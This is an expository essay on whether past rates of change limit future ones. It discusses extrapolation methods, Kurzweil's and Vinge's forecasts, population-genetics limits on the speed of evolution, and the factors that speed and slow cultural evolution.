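# Extrapolating past rates of change, and the argument from genetic to cultural evolution

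## The argument and the terms it uses

Extrapolation is forecasting by continuing a pattern found in past data. A city planner who expects the population to grow next decade as it grew last decade is extrapolating, using a routine statistical method. Anyone who doubts that the next fifty years could change human life much more than the last fifty did is also extrapolating. This doubt assumes much more than the planner's forecast does, because it takes the past pace of change as a guide to how fast the world can change at all.

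A common objection to that bet comes from the history of life. For billions of years, living things adapted through genetic evolution, which is slow. Then humans began to pass on large amounts of knowledge and skill by teaching and imitation, and their way of life started to change far faster than their genes. Anyone who had used the earlier record to estimate how fast change could happen would have been badly wrong. On this view, slow change in the past does not rule out fast change in the future. How much that proves depends on facts about evolution, economic growth and old forecasts, and on what people mean by "the pace of the past", which is not obvious.

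### Three ways to continue a series

In *Extrapolation for Time-Series and Cross-Sectional Data*, a review for working forecasters, Armstrong (2001) says the method's basic assumption is that the variable will go on behaving as it has behaved. Pure extrapolation uses only the variable's past values. The assumption allows several different rules, because "as it has behaved" can refer to several features of those values.

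A forecaster who wants to continue the series 100, 110, 121 "at the same rate" could hold the level constant, add the last increase (11) at each step, or add 10% at each step.

| What stays constant | After 10 more steps | After 50 more steps |
|---|---|---|
| The level | 121 | 121 |
| The added amount | 231 | 671 |
| The percentage | about 314 | about 14,200 |

Constant percentage growth fits the three numbers exactly, but so does adding an amount that rises by one each time (10, 11, 12 and so on), so the data don't determine which rule to use. The second rule gives 286 after ten steps.

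Two terms help distinguish the readings. The growth rate of a quantity is its change per unit of time as a share of its current level. Its doubling time is the time it takes to double at its current growth rate. At 10% per step, the doubling time is about 7.3 steps, and it stays constant as long as the growth rate does. If the quantity instead gains 11 at every step, its growth rate falls from 9.1% at the first new step to 5% at the tenth, and its doubling time rises from about 8 steps to about 14. So a person who expects "the same amount of change as before" is forecasting a falling growth rate.

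The disagreement between the rules grows with the forecast horizon, the time between making a forecast and the date it is about. *Simple forecasting models*, a set of teaching notes from Duke University, describes forecasting a distant date by predicting one period ahead, adding the prediction to the data as though it had already happened, and repeating. The procedure has no built-in stopping point. The margin of error also depends on the model. In a random walk, where each value is the last one plus a random change, the margin grows with the square root of the horizon, so it is ten times as wide at 100 steps as at one. In a straight-line trend model, the margin hardly widens because the model assumes that the line will not change, and the notes warn that such margins are usually too narrow.

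An extrapolation also depends on what is measured. Armstrong's example is the American price of gasoline, which rose from 1962 to 1981. Extending that series would give a forecast of a further rise, but when he adjusts for inflation, most of the increase disappears, apart from a jump in the last three years. Unlike the price of gasoline, "the pace of change" in general has no agreed unit.

The futurist Ray Kurzweil based his outlook on this ambiguity. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) recalls a panellist who said that self-replicating nanotechnology was a hundred years away. Kurzweil accepted that it would take a century of progress at the current rate, but he believed that the rate was doubling every decade, so it would take only 25 calendar years. They agreed on how much progress was needed but disagreed about what to hold constant. The same assumption gave Kurzweil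 some 20,000 years' worth of progress for the twenty-first century, compared with 100 at a constant rate. The figure is right if progress throughout each decade runs at the rate reached by the decade's end: ten years at double the current rate, ten at four times, and so on up to ten at 1,024 times, which makes 20,460. If the rate doubles smoothly, the total is nearer 14,800.

### The argument step by step

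The argument from genetic to cultural evolution runs as follows.

1. Genetic evolution set the pace of adaptation for most of life's history, and it is slow for known reasons.
2. Culture does not work under the constraints that make genetic evolution slow.
3. The rate of an old process does not bound the rate of a new one.
4. So a slow past does not rule out a rapid transformation.

Step 1 rests on the fact that a useful gene spreads only as its carriers leave more descendants than others do, which takes generations. Several theorists have used this to derive speed limits, which are upper bounds on how much adaptation selection can produce per generation. *No Speed Limit For Evolution*, an essay about three of these bounds, objects that all of them leave out genetic engineering and that two also leave out cultural inheritance. The objection about cultural inheritance is a short version of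 the whole argument. The essay also suggests that technological progress may be limited by the number and type of experiments that can run at once and by the resources for them.

Step 2 is about cultural evolution, meaning change over time in the knowledge, skills, customs and tools that people learn from one another. People can pass on an idea without having children, and it can reach strangers within a lifetime.

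The argument depends mostly on step 3. This step seems almost self-evident, because a limit that follows from births and deaths doesn't apply to a process that works without them. But it holds only if the new process can advance without waiting for the old one. If every new tool had required a new kind of brain, toolmaking could have advanced only as fast as genes changed.

The biologist Richard Dawkins saw the need for this condition. In *Memes*, the eleventh chapter of *The Selfish Gene* (Dawkins, 1976), he argues that evolution will occur wherever there are replicators, things that make copies of themselves. DNA has been the only one worth mentioning for more than three billion years, but he sees no reason why it should remain so. When a new replicator appears, he argues, it starts its own evolution, which need not be subservient to the old one. His candidate is the meme, a unit of culture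 such as a tune or a way of making pots, and he writes that its rate of change "leaves the old gene panting far behind". His example is the English language. Some twenty generations connect Chaucer to a modern Englishman, and the two could not hold a conversation.

That example is vivid, but it is not a measurement, and Dawkins also mentions facts that should temper it. He says that European science stagnated between the Greeks and the Renaissance. He also describes the saddleback, a New Zealand bird that passes on its songs by imitation and occasionally produces a new one by miscopying an old one. Saddlebacks therefore have cultural evolution but have had no technological revolution. Freedom from genetic limits is evidently not enough to make change fast.

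According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cultural Evolution* (2007), memetics never became well established among scientists, partly because people learning an idea often reconstruct it from their own background knowledge instead of copying it faithfully. This does little to weaken the argument, because most researchers in the field study cultural evolution without assuming any cultural replicators, and step 2 requires only that people learn from one another.

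Dawkins was trying to explain human culture, whereas the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge used the comparison to make a forecast. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, observes that animals often adapt no faster than natural selection allows, because each variant has to be tried out in the world. Humans can run the trial in their heads, and so solve many problems "thousands of times faster than natural selection". Vinge argues that if people built machines that ran such trials faster still, the result would differ from the human past as much as humans differ from other animals.

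Vinge's version shows a gap in the four steps. People who doubt that this century will see a transformation are usually extrapolating from the last hundred years or so, when change was already cultural, rather than from the age of single-celled life. That cultural evolution was faster than genetic evolution does not show that anything will be faster than culture as it now works. The argument needs a second change of process. Vinge proposed superhuman intelligence as that change and used the shift from genes to culture as a precedent, which is weak support because the shift has happened only once.

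Yudkowsky (2008), in *Surprised by Brains*, presents the precedent as a dialogue between two observers who have watched life evolve and now meet the first talking humans. The Skeptic points out that animal brains have existed for hundreds of millions of years without doing anything remarkable, and allows that brains might be 50% faster than natural selection. The Believer guesses a factor of a thousand. When pressed for his boldest prediction, he says that in a billion years brains will be able to design a machine of a thousand parts in a decade. Even this greatly underestimates what humans went on to do. But Yudkowsky wrote the dialogue with hindsight, and the Skeptic's reasoning would have led to accurate predictions at almost any earlier time.

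### Three claims that people run together

The Skeptic's long run of being right is a reason to pull apart three claims that tend to travel together in these debates:

- The past pace is not a ceiling.
- Extrapolation forecasts badly.
- Rapid change is likely.

One clear case is enough to show that past rates of change don't set an upper limit on future ones, and the shift from genetic to cultural evolution may well be that case. But one case is very little evidence about whether extrapolation forecasts badly. Testing that requires collecting many forecasts, scoring them, and comparing them with what other methods predicted for the same questions. A forecaster who predicted every century for ten million years that the next century would bring no more change than the last, and who was wrong only at the very end, would have been right 99.999% of the time but would have missed the event that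 mattered most. People who care about ordinary accuracy will draw a different lesson from that record than people who care about rare upheavals.

Bad forecasts do not make rapid change likely either. A trend forecast can be wrong because the trend sped up or because it stopped. Armstrong thought that collusion among oil producers had caused the jump in gasoline prices after 1978 and that, as economists generally hold, collusion does not last. He therefore advised trimming those years from the data before making a long-range forecast. If he was right, simply extending the trend would have predicted too much change. Evidence that extrapolation is unreliable is therefore a reason to consider a wider range of futures, including both faster and slower change than the trend implies.

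Armstrong rated four kinds of data for forecasting: historical records, analogous situations, laboratory experiments and field experiments. He ranked historical records first for forecasting the effects of small changes and last for large ones. These are one expert's ratings, but they fit the intuition that extrapolating trends works until something big happens. They are hard to apply to the question at hand, because a forecaster must already expect a large change before she has grounds for setting the historical record aside, and whether to expect one is what people are arguing about.

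The claim that rapid change is likely therefore needs separate evidence about what the new process is, whether it will arrive and what might slow it down. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* tries to make such a case for AI. It describes three feedback loops, in which AI systems improve AI software, chip technology and chip production, and examines which of them would have to close for progress to accelerate. One may doubt that the loops are strong enough, but that is a dispute about mechanisms, and the fact that cultural evolution was once faster than genetic evolution does little to settle it.

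Yudkowsky had made a similar distinction a year before his dialogue, in an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007). He separated a modest claim from a strong one within one school of thought about technological acceleration. The modest claim was that the recent past is a poor guide to how much change to expect. The strong claim was that technology follows smooth curves, so one can predict fairly precisely when inventions will arrive. A person can believe both, but doing so means rejecting one use of past data while accepting another.

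### Forecasts of rapid change that are themselves extrapolations

Kurzweil is the clearest example of someone who extrapolates past rates of change. In *Kurzweil's Law* (2005), a public lecture, he criticised people for imagining that the future will move at the pace of the past. He then recommended studying the last twenty years to learn about the next ten. Assuming that the rate of progress doubles about every decade, he expected the next 90 years to bring as much change as the last 10,000. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) recounts his repeated forecasts of an AI that can do anything a human can by 2029 and of a "Singularity" by 2045, and traces them to an exponential trend that he believes makes the outcome inevitable.

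So a general case against extrapolation also counts against Kurzweil. *Ray Kurzweil and the Singularity* extends an accelerating curve of this kind into the future. After fifteen cycles, some 27 years on, a doubling would take roughly eight hours, and all the technical and scientific change of the twentieth century would have to fit into that time. The appendix calls this absurd. It accepts that exponential patterns, such as the steady doubling of transistor density on chips, can persist for a while in isolated areas, but denies that this justifies extrapolating them to history as a whole.

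Kurzweil's answer is that his trend has already continued through several changes of process. He plotted the computing speed that $1,000 would buy for 49 machines across the twentieth century. By his count, the underlying technology changed four times, yet the doubling time fell from three years in the period before 1950 to one year by 2001. He expected transistors to stop shrinking by 2019 and something else to take over. If technology works this way, a change of process need not break a trend, and the shift from genes to culture need not have broken one either. Kurzweil treats that shift as one more stage in a single acceleration that began with the first cells, whereas the four-step argument relies on it as a case where the old rate stopped being informative, and it is hard to accept both readings at once.

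Vinge's essay also uses extrapolation to date the arrival of superhuman intelligence. He wrote that he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He based this largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware over the preceding decades. He thought progress would then accelerate because faster minds would solve problems faster, including the problem of building still faster minds. Doubts about extrapolation weaken his dates but not this argument for acceleration. Vinge also described how the trend might fail. If single neurons compute far more than most people assumed, he wrote, the hardware of the time could be ten orders of magnitude short of a brain, and the curves might level off in the early 2000s because designers could no longer manage the complexity. In that case the singularity might never come.

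## What limits the speed of genetic evolution

A useful gene variant spreads only through its carriers' offspring, and no animal can have an unlimited number of them. This indisputable limit is one of the reasons behind step 1 of the argument. In *Haldane's Dilemma*, Nelson (2015) imagines a population of 10,000 in which each individual has ten offspring. If a new variant appears in one individual, at most ten individuals can carry it in the next generation and a hundred in the one after. Even if every carrier's offspring survived, the variant would need four generations to reach the whole population.

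Real advantages are usually much smaller, perhaps 1% more surviving offspring. Because a habitat holds a roughly constant number of animals, carriers can increase only when others die early, fail to mate or have fewer young. Geneticists count all of these as selective deaths. They disagree about how much adaptation a given number of these deaths produces.

### The cost of replacing one gene variant

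The geneticist J. B. S. Haldane worked out a price in 1957. His paper on the cost of natural selection appears in *Selected genetic papers* (Haldane, 1990). In the simplest case, each organism has one copy of each gene. A share p of the population has the better variant, and the remaining share q has the old one. If carriers of the old variant are less likely to survive by a small fraction k, selection kills a share kq of the population in each generation, and q falls by about kq(1 − q). Dividing the first quantity by the second gives the deaths per unit of progress, 1/(1 − q), and k drops out. Adding these up from start to finish gives the total cost:

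D = −ln p₀

Here p₀ is the better variant's starting frequency, ln is the natural logarithm, and D is the number of selective deaths as a multiple of the population size. If the variant starts at 1 in 10,000, replacement requires selective deaths equal to 9.2 times the population size. Stronger selection completes the replacement in fewer generations, but the number of deaths stays about the same unless selection is very severe.

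Most animals carry two copies of each gene, which raises the cost if a single copy of the better variant gives less than the full benefit. Nelson tabulates the cost for several cases:

| Starting frequency | Full benefit from one copy | Half the benefit from one copy | Benefit only from two copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 2.3 | 4.6 | 11 |
| 1 in 100 | 4.6 | 9.2 | 103 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 9.2 | 18.4 | about 10,000 |

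The last column rises so steeply because a rare variant is almost never paired with another copy of itself, so selection has hardly anything to act on. Haldane thought such variants would usually start at a frequency of about 1 in 100. He put the usual range of costs at 10 to 100 and took 30 as representative.

To turn the cost into a speed, he also needed to know how intense selection usually is. He thought about 10% per generation was realistic, and 30 divided by 0.1 gives one replacement every 300 generations. The speed depends as much on this guess as on the calculated cost. If selection halved a species' reproductive capacity, the same formula would give one replacement every 43 generations. At one every 7.5 generations, the average animal would have only 2% of the fitness of the best possible one, which he considered hardly compatible with survival.

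Haldane compared his result with the fossil record. By his calculation, two species that differ at 1,000 genes would need at least 300,000 generations to diverge, and one estimate from fossils was that a new mammal species takes about 500,000 years to form. He found the agreement satisfactory, but it only weakly supports his result because the figure of 1,000 genes was an assumption. He also expected his conclusions to need "drastic revision".

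### Whether many replacements can share the same deaths

According to Nelson, the geneticist Motoo Kimura used molecular data to estimate that mammals replace one DNA letter about every 1.8 years, far more often than the limit of once in 300 generations. Kimura concluded that most of these replacements are neutral, meaning that they neither help nor harm and spread by chance. Neutral replacements require no selective deaths, so the limit does not apply to them.

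Haldane's rate would allow about 1,670 adaptive replacements in each line over the 500,000 generations or so since humans and chimpanzees separated. Nelson doubts that so few could account for the differences between the two species. But nobody knows how many it took, so the doubt rests mostly on intuition.

Other biologists thought that Haldane had overestimated the cost of selection. In *Natural selection and gene substitution*, Kimura and Crow report an argument by the mathematician William Feller that Haldane neglected how selection changes the population, and that the cost may therefore be much lower. Darlington compared six hypothetical cases and also judged the cost overstated, but still so high that complex organisms never finish adapting to their surroundings.

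The title of Frozen Evolution's *Haldane’s dilemma applies only to hard selection* states a more basic objection. Under hard selection, an animal with the wrong genes dies whatever its neighbours are like. Under soft selection, animals compete for a fixed number of places, so most of the deaths would happen anyway, and genes affect only which animals die.

How much this helps depends on how selection combines many small differences. In an example Nelson bases on an argument by the biologist George Williams, an average animal has the worse version of 1,000 genes, and each one reduces its number of offspring by 1%. If the effects multiply, an animal with every better version would leave more than 23,000 times as many offspring as the average animal, which is impossible for a mammal. But selection doesn't require such an animal to exist. John Maynard Smith supposed that the half of the population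 with the fewest better versions dies in each generation. Whether an animal survives then depends only on how it ranks against the others, and selection can act on 25,000 genes or more at once if the better versions are already fairly common.

Nelson replies that real genomes and families are finite. That doesn't answer Maynard Smith, whose calculation uses a finite number of genes and a death rate that many species exceed. A more relevant objection would be that selection in nature rarely separates animals so cleanly.

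### Selection measured in bits

The limit can also be stated in bits, and the same dispute arises. A bit is the information needed to choose between two equally likely possibilities. If two of a couple's four offspring survive, selection supplies at most log₂(4/2) = 1 bit. If two of sixteen survive, it supplies at most log₂(16/2) = 3 bits. These are upper bounds because accidental deaths unrelated to genes supply no information.

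In 1961, Kimura proposed that a population that doubles in each generation before selection cuts it back can gain at most 1 bit of information per generation. Robert Worden derived a more general formula in 1995 and restated it in *A Speed Limit for Evolution* (2022). Under this formula, if a pair has N offspring on average, the whole species can gain at most about log₂(N/2) bits per generation in the long run.

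If every pair has four offspring, a rare variant's share of the population can at most double in one generation. A variant that starts at 1 in 1,024 needs ten doublings to reach everyone. Picking out one possibility in 1,024 takes 10 bits, which gives the figure of 1 bit per generation. The calculation uses the same logarithm as Haldane's, with base 2 instead of base e.

Worden counts only information that appears in observable traits. If one species has an even mix of blue and brown eyes and another has only blue, the second has 1 bit more. All traits share the information gained in each generation, so he expects the design of the brain to gain less than 1 bit per generation. He infers that evolution over the last two million years can have added at most a few percent to the design information in the human brain.

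### What recombination changes

In 1999, the physicist David MacKay reached a very different result, which Worden quotes and disputes. In MacKay's model, a genome is a list of G positions, each good or bad, and an animal's fitness is its number of good positions. The population doubles each generation, and then the less fit half dies. If mutation is the only source of variation, the population gains up to about 1 bit per generation. With recombination, where each offspring gets a mix of its parents' genes, the gain is on the order of √G bits per generation.

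If a genome has 10,000 positions, each equally likely to be good or bad, the average animal has 5,000 good positions, with a standard deviation of 50. After the half with fewer good positions dies, the survivors average about 5,040. If they reproduced by copying themselves, the variation would soon run out. Recombination creates a new spread around the new average, so the next round of deaths can add a similar amount. For a genome of 100 million positions, the gain would be on the order of 10,000 per generation.

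Worden objects that MacKay never properly defines information. This is a fair criticism of the count, since a random genome already scores 5,000. If information is instead measured as a departure from chance, raising every position's probability of being good from 50% to 50.4% adds only about half a bit across the whole genome. But this quantity grows with the square of the shift. If recombination restored the full spread each generation, ten generations would raise the probability to 54%, or about 46 bits. A limit of 1 bit per generation would allow only 10 bits, so the model exceeds the limit even on this stricter measure.

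His other objection is that fitness is not a sum. Proteins fold in complicated ways, and a chain of chemical reactions fails if any link fails, so he thinks fitness must be at least a product. A product alone does little to weaken MacKay's result, because survival in the model depends on rank, and ranking animals by a product gives the same order as ranking them by the sum of the factors' logarithms. A more serious problem arises when a variant helps only alongside several others, as in a new organ, because shuffling then also breaks up good combinations.

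Worden's own example also depends on whether improvements can spread at the same time. He imagines a new trait that takes 40 bits, which a species acquires in ten stages, each raising fitness by 2%. He allows about 130 generations per stage, or 1,300 in total, which gives 0.03 bits per generation. Adding the stages together is right if each improvement is useless without the one before. But if the ten improvements are independent, recombination lets them spread simultaneously, and the whole process could take little longer than one stage.

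### A more general bound

Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, proved a bound that covers populations with and without recombination. They define information as the difference, in bits, between the probability distribution of what a population might become under selection and the distribution of what it might become through mutation and chance alone. If selection fixes the DNA letter at n positions, so that evolution would produce the same letters there every time, the genome holds 2n bits, because each letter is one of four. If selection only makes a letter somewhat more likely, the position holds a fraction of a bit.

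The bound is:

information gained per generation ≤ k × N × C

N is the population size, and k is 1 for asexual reproduction and 2 for sexual reproduction if selection affects the choice of both parents. C measures the variation in fitness. It is the average of w log₂ w across the population, where w is an animal's fitness divided by the average fitness. If all animals are equally fit, C is 0 and selection adds nothing. If half leave no offspring and the other half leave twice the average, C is 1 bit.

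Kimura and Worden arrived at that figure of 1 bit, and the new bound is at least N times as large. Population size matters because each birth involves a separate draw of a parent, and selection can bias every draw. Very strong selection makes the draws redundant. If one carrier's offspring replace a whole population of 100 in a single generation, all 100 births repeat the same choice, and selection yields only 1 bit per unit of C. When selection changes the odds for each variant only slightly, the yield can reach N bits per unit. The earlier derivations missed this because they left out chance.

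The theorem holds for the standard models of population genetics, but the limit it sets is very high. Hledík and colleagues consider an effective population of 10,000 with modest variation in fitness (C = 0.03). The limit would then be 600 bits per generation, enough to specify a tenth of the human genome in a million generations. They think this is unlikely to have happened, because some selection was probably strong and therefore inefficient, and changing conditions could have reversed earlier gains.

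So the general bound can't explain why evolution has been as slow as it has. A shortage of beneficial mutations may be part of the reason. Nelson estimates that about one appears per generation in a human population of 10,000, and that each has roughly a 1 in 5,000 chance of spreading to everyone. Over 500,000 generations, that gives about 100 adaptive replacements. But he takes the frequency of beneficial mutations from an experiment on bacteria, and the inputs he considers most likely give anywhere from about 3 to nearly 10,000 replacements.

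### How much information selection can maintain

A species also has to maintain its existing adaptations, because copying errors damage genes in every generation. In *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound* (2007), Yudkowsky tried to calculate how much information selection can protect. He began with the rule geneticists call "one mutation, one death". Each harmful mutation leads to about one death on average, however mild it is, because a milder mutation spreads further before it kills anyone.

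Mammals make about one copying error per 100 million DNA letters in each generation. Yudkowsky assumed that selection supplies about 1 bit of information per generation and concluded that it could maintain at most 100 million meaningful letters, or 25 megabytes at 2 bits per letter. The human genome has about 3 billion letters, so almost all of it would have to be junk.

Yudkowsky then wrote a simulation to check the argument, and the results didn't match it. In his program, each pair of parents had four children and the fitter half of the population survived. Wei Dai, who took part in the discussion of the essay, rewrote the program and reported that the amount of information selection could maintain varied with the inverse square of the mutation rate. In the simulations, a tenfold drop in the mutation rate allowed a hundred times as much information, rather than the ten times expected from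 Yudkowsky's reasoning.

According to a summary on the online forum LessWrong, the argument fails because one death can remove many mutations, even if every mutation leads to one death. The animals with the largest number of harmful mutations are the most likely to die. Yudkowsky withdrew the 25-megabyte figure but still thought that a gain of around 1 bit per generation fitted the observed history of life, since nobody sees species gaining thousands of bits at a time.

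Hledík and colleagues find both patterns in a single model. Under strong selection, the number of bits a population can maintain per unit of C is about 0.69 divided by the mutation rate. For mammals that is about 70 million bits, or 9 megabytes, not far from Yudkowsky's estimate. Under weak selection, the figure for a population of 10,000 is about a trillion bits, far more than the genome can hold, and in very large populations it is proportional to the inverse square of the mutation rate. In one of their simulations, each of 1,000 genes held only 0.088 bits, barely distinguishable from chance, but together they held 88 bits and shifted the trait substantially. These results are for particular models. Hledík and colleagues could not derive a general limit on maintenance, and they caution that interactions between genes can make maintenance harder.

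### Why one trait can still change fast

The firmest limit is that a single variant cannot spread faster than its carriers can breed. The bound of Hledík and colleagues is firm within the standard models. Haldane's 300 generations, the limit of 1 bit and the 25 megabytes all depend on further assumptions about how strong selection is and how it combines the effects of many genes. Step 1 of the argument does not need those three figures. However much a species can gain in one generation, it cannot gain more until the next is born, which in humans takes about 30 years by Nelson's figure.

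A single trait can still change quickly under these limits, because they apply to the total across all traits and selection can fall almost entirely on one. Haldane attributed the rapid darkening of the peppered moth to intense selection on a change that depended mainly on one gene. A trait with plenty of existing variation can also respond quickly, because a variant that is already common requires fewer deaths to spread. One that a tenth of the population already carries requires a quarter as many as one that starts at 1 in 10,000.

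Haldane also allowed for rapid change in many genes when a species enters a habitat without competitors, as the first land vertebrates did. Such a species could survive even if poor adaptation left it with only a tenth of its descendants' capacity to increase. His formula would then give one replacement about every 13 generations. He thought such episodes were important but rare.

A burst of change in one trait is therefore a poor guide to how fast a species can build new adaptations. Worden gives an extreme hypothetical case in which moles lost their eyes because one gene switched off eye development, while the other genes for building eyes stayed intact. Descendants that returned to the light could regain eyes within a few generations, far faster than his limit allows for a new organ, because most of the necessary information would still be in their DNA.

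## How culture gets past these limits, and what still slows it

Boyd, Richerson and Henrich, in *The cultural evolution of technology*, use the hanging nests of the village weaver, an African bird, to show that genetic evolution can produce elaborate artefacts. The bird knots grass into a ring, then weaves an egg chamber and an entrance, and it does not learn this from other weavers. Boyd and his colleagues argue that until recently human tools were not obviously more complex than these nests, and that the big difference was speed. Every village weaver builds the same kind of nest, whereas humans spread out of Africa about 60,000 years ago and by 10,000 years ago had worked out how to live in almost every habitat on land.

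According to step 2 of the argument, culture changes this fast because it is free from the constraints on genes, though it is freer from some of those constraints than from others.

### Learning, improving, choosing and storing

A child gets her genes once, from two people, but she can learn from anyone she can watch or talk to, and can teach others long before she is old enough to have children. Waring and Wood, in *Cultural inheritance is driving a major transition in human evolution*, define a cultural generation as the time between learning something and passing it on, which can be as short as a few seconds, compared with decades for a genetic generation. Some animals learn socially without getting the full benefit. Richerson, Boyd and Efferson (2024), in *Agentic processes in cultural evolution*, point out that young chimpanzees learn mostly from their mothers, so a better technique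 has little chance to spread beyond the family.

People can also improve a skill before they pass it on. A toolmaker who notices that a handle keeps splitting can change the design and teach only the new one, whereas genetic mutations occur regardless of whether they help. As Richerson and colleagues note, a population can tolerate more frequent changes to its culture than to its genes if the cultural changes are better than random.

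But individuals can invent less on their own than one might expect. In 1846, Sir John Franklin's expedition became trapped in the Canadian Arctic and spent its second winter on King William Island, where Inuit had lived for centuries. The area was rich in game, yet every member of the expedition died. Boyd and colleagues infer that even capable people could not invent kayaks, seal harpoons and snow houses in two years, though their lives depended on it. One disaster could have other causes, but they say many stranded explorers fared much the same. In their view, such tools come from small improvements by many people over generations.

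People can select among ideas without anyone dying. A hunter, for example, can try two arrowheads and keep the one that flies better. Haldane's cost of selection, the total number of deaths needed to replace one gene variant, therefore has no direct counterpart in culture, and people can replace many practices at once, several times in a lifetime. Some cultural selection still happens through deaths. Richerson and colleagues suggest that Polynesian voyagers with better boats more often survived to pass on their designs. Where people can't safely compare the alternatives, culture may have to evolve in much the same way as genes.

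Finally, people can store knowledge outside their bodies. A skill that exists only in memory is lost when the last person who has it dies, but if it's written down, a stranger can learn it a century later. Writing is only about 5,000 years old, however, so it can't explain how people settled most of the world before then.

Waring and Wood compare the two kinds of inheritance using the breeder's equation, which animal breeders use to predict how a trait will respond to selection:

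change per year = h² × S / G

S is how far the individuals chosen as parents, or as models to copy, differ from the average. The heritability h² is the share of variation in the trait that comes from inheritance. G is the generation time in years. If S is 10 units and h² is 0.4, a trait changes by 0.16 units a year when a generation lasts 25 years and by 4 units a year when it lasts one year.

Only the difference in G clearly favours culture. Waring and Wood expect cultural heritability to vary a lot between domains. Learning from many people tends to reduce S, because it averages good models with bad ones, while seeking the best performers raises it.

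### The same curve at two speeds

Suppose a new gene variant appears in a population of 10,000 people, and each copy gives a 1% advantage. Everyone carries two copies of the gene, so the variant starts as one copy in 20,000. Its odds, meaning the number of copies that have the variant divided by the number that don't, then grow by 1% per generation. Its share of the population follows an S-shaped curve, which rises slowly at first, fastest in the middle and slowly again at the end. Going from one copy to all but one takes about

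2 ln(2N) / s

generations, where N is the number of people and s is the advantage. That gives roughly 2,000 generations, or 50,000 years at 25 years each. The formula assumes that the variant survives its first few generations, when chance usually eliminates even a useful one.

Now suppose that one of the 10,000 people finds a better way to store grain, and that the ratio of users to non-users doubles every year. The number of users also doubles yearly at first, then grows more slowly as fewer people are left to convert. The curve has the same shape, but going from one user to all but one takes about 27 years.

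The yearly doubling is an assumption. Other assumptions give very different results:

| What spreads | Growth in the odds | Time to spread |
|---|---|---|
| Gene variant | 1% per generation | about 50,000 years |
| Practice | 1% per year | about 1,800 years |
| Practice | doubling every decade | about 270 years |
| Practice | doubling every year | about 27 years |

In the example, the practice spreads nearly 2,000 times as fast as the gene. Replacing a 25-year generation with a one-year step accounts for a factor of about 25. The remaining factor is about 70, and most of it comes from assuming that the practice doubles at each step while the gene gains only 1%. The shorter step is a real feature of culture, but a practice may not double every year if it is only slightly better than its rival or its benefits are hard to see.

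The 1% advantage is also an assumption, and some genes have had a larger one. Boyd and colleagues mention the variant that lets adults in northern Europe digest milk, which became fairly common within about 5,000 years. With a 10% advantage, the formula gives a time of 5,000 years, which is still nearly 200 times as long as the practice takes to spread under yearly doubling.

### Hawking's count of bits

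In *Life in the Universe*, the physicist Stephen Hawking (1996) compared how much information genetic and cultural evolution add. He estimated that the useful information in human DNA had changed by a few million bits in the several million years since our ancestors split from other apes, or about one bit a year. About 50,000 new books came out in English each year, each with roughly two million bits, or 100 billion bits in total.

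The DNA figure includes only information that Hawking considered useful, whereas the book figure includes every word printed, however false or repetitive. He acknowledged that most of the information in books was "garbage" but said that useful information still accumulated millions, if not billions, of times faster in books than in DNA. He did not explain how he had estimated the useful share.

For books to add a million useful bits a year, the lower end of his range, only one bit in 100,000 has to be useful. That is equivalent to half a paperback from a year of English publishing. The upper end requires one bit in 100, equivalent to 500 books containing only new and useful information.

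The DNA figure is also rough. One bit a year is about 30 bits per generation, which is 30 times Kimura's proposed limit but only a twentieth of the 600 bits that the more general bound allowed in one example. An error of that size matters little when the ratio is a million. A fairer comparison would count only the information in books that people tested, kept and used, since selection has already filtered the useful part of the genome in a similar way, but that would be much harder to measure. Hawking's estimate also describes a culture with printing presses and a large publishing industry, so it implies little about how fast culture changed for most of its history.

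### What slows culture

When people can't easily judge which of two practices is better, they often adopt the more common one. This is sensible for an individual, but it puts new ideas at a disadvantage because every new idea starts out rare. In 1985, Boyd and Richerson published a simple model of such conformity. With a term added for the benefits of the new practice, its share p changes at each step by

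p(1 − p) × [B + D(2p − 1)]

B is how strongly people favour the practice for its benefits, and D is how strongly they favour whatever is common. While the practice is rare, the bracket is close to B − D, so the practice spreads only if B is greater than D. If B is 0.1 and D is 0.3, a better practice dies out unless at least a third of the population already uses it. But conformity also helps a group keep a good practice when some members copy it badly.

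A population can also lose skills that it already has. Henrich modelled this in a 2004 paper on Tasmania. In his model, everyone tries to copy the most skilled person. A typical learner falls short by an amount α, but results vary by an amount that depends on β, and a few learners surpass their model. In each generation, the average skill changes by

−α + β(0.577 + ln N)

The first term is the loss from imperfect copying. The second grows with the population size N, because a larger group of learners is more likely to include someone who does exceptionally well. Skill declines if the population is below e^(α/β − 0.577). If α is seven times β, the threshold is about 600 people. If it is nine times β, as it might be for a harder skill, the threshold is about 4,500.

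Rising seas cut Tasmania off from Australia more than 10,000 years ago, and it had perhaps 4,000 inhabitants when Europeans arrived. Archaeologists have found that Tasmanians stopped making bone tools and eating fish thousands of years before then. Henrich argued that the population was too small to maintain its more difficult skills.

The anthropologist Dwight Read replied in 2006 that conditions such as the risk of going hungry explain the complexity of hunter-gatherers' tools better than population size does. In 2016, Krist Vaesen and colleagues argued more generally that population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity, criticising both the evidence and the assumption that people copy the most skilled person. However, Waring and Wood cite a study in Oceania that supports Henrich, which found that larger populations had more complex technology. The model shows that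 a small population could cause a loss of skills, but not that it did so in Tasmania, because the threshold depends heavily on a ratio that is hard to measure for any real skill.

Much longer periods of slow change are harder to explain away. Early humans made Acheulean hand axes, large stone tools worked on both faces, for more than a million years, or some 40,000 generations, with little change to the basic design. Perhaps their makers copied too inaccurately, or lived in groups too small and scattered, for improvements to accumulate. In 2016, Raymond Corbey and colleagues suggested instead that the form of the hand axe was at least partly under genetic control. If so, the hand axe, like the weaver's nest, is poor evidence that culture itself can be slow. But it would also mean that even our ancestors' toolmaking remained tied to genes for a very long time.

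Our species is about 300,000 years old, and its early record doesn't show a rapid takeoff either. Richerson and colleagues describe cultural progress as more or less steady through most of the Pleistocene, the period of ice ages that ended about 11,700 years ago. They think the mental and social abilities needed for cumulative culture existed tens of thousands of years before human impact on the planet began to accelerate sharply. So a species can be capable of cumulative culture long before it produces fast change.

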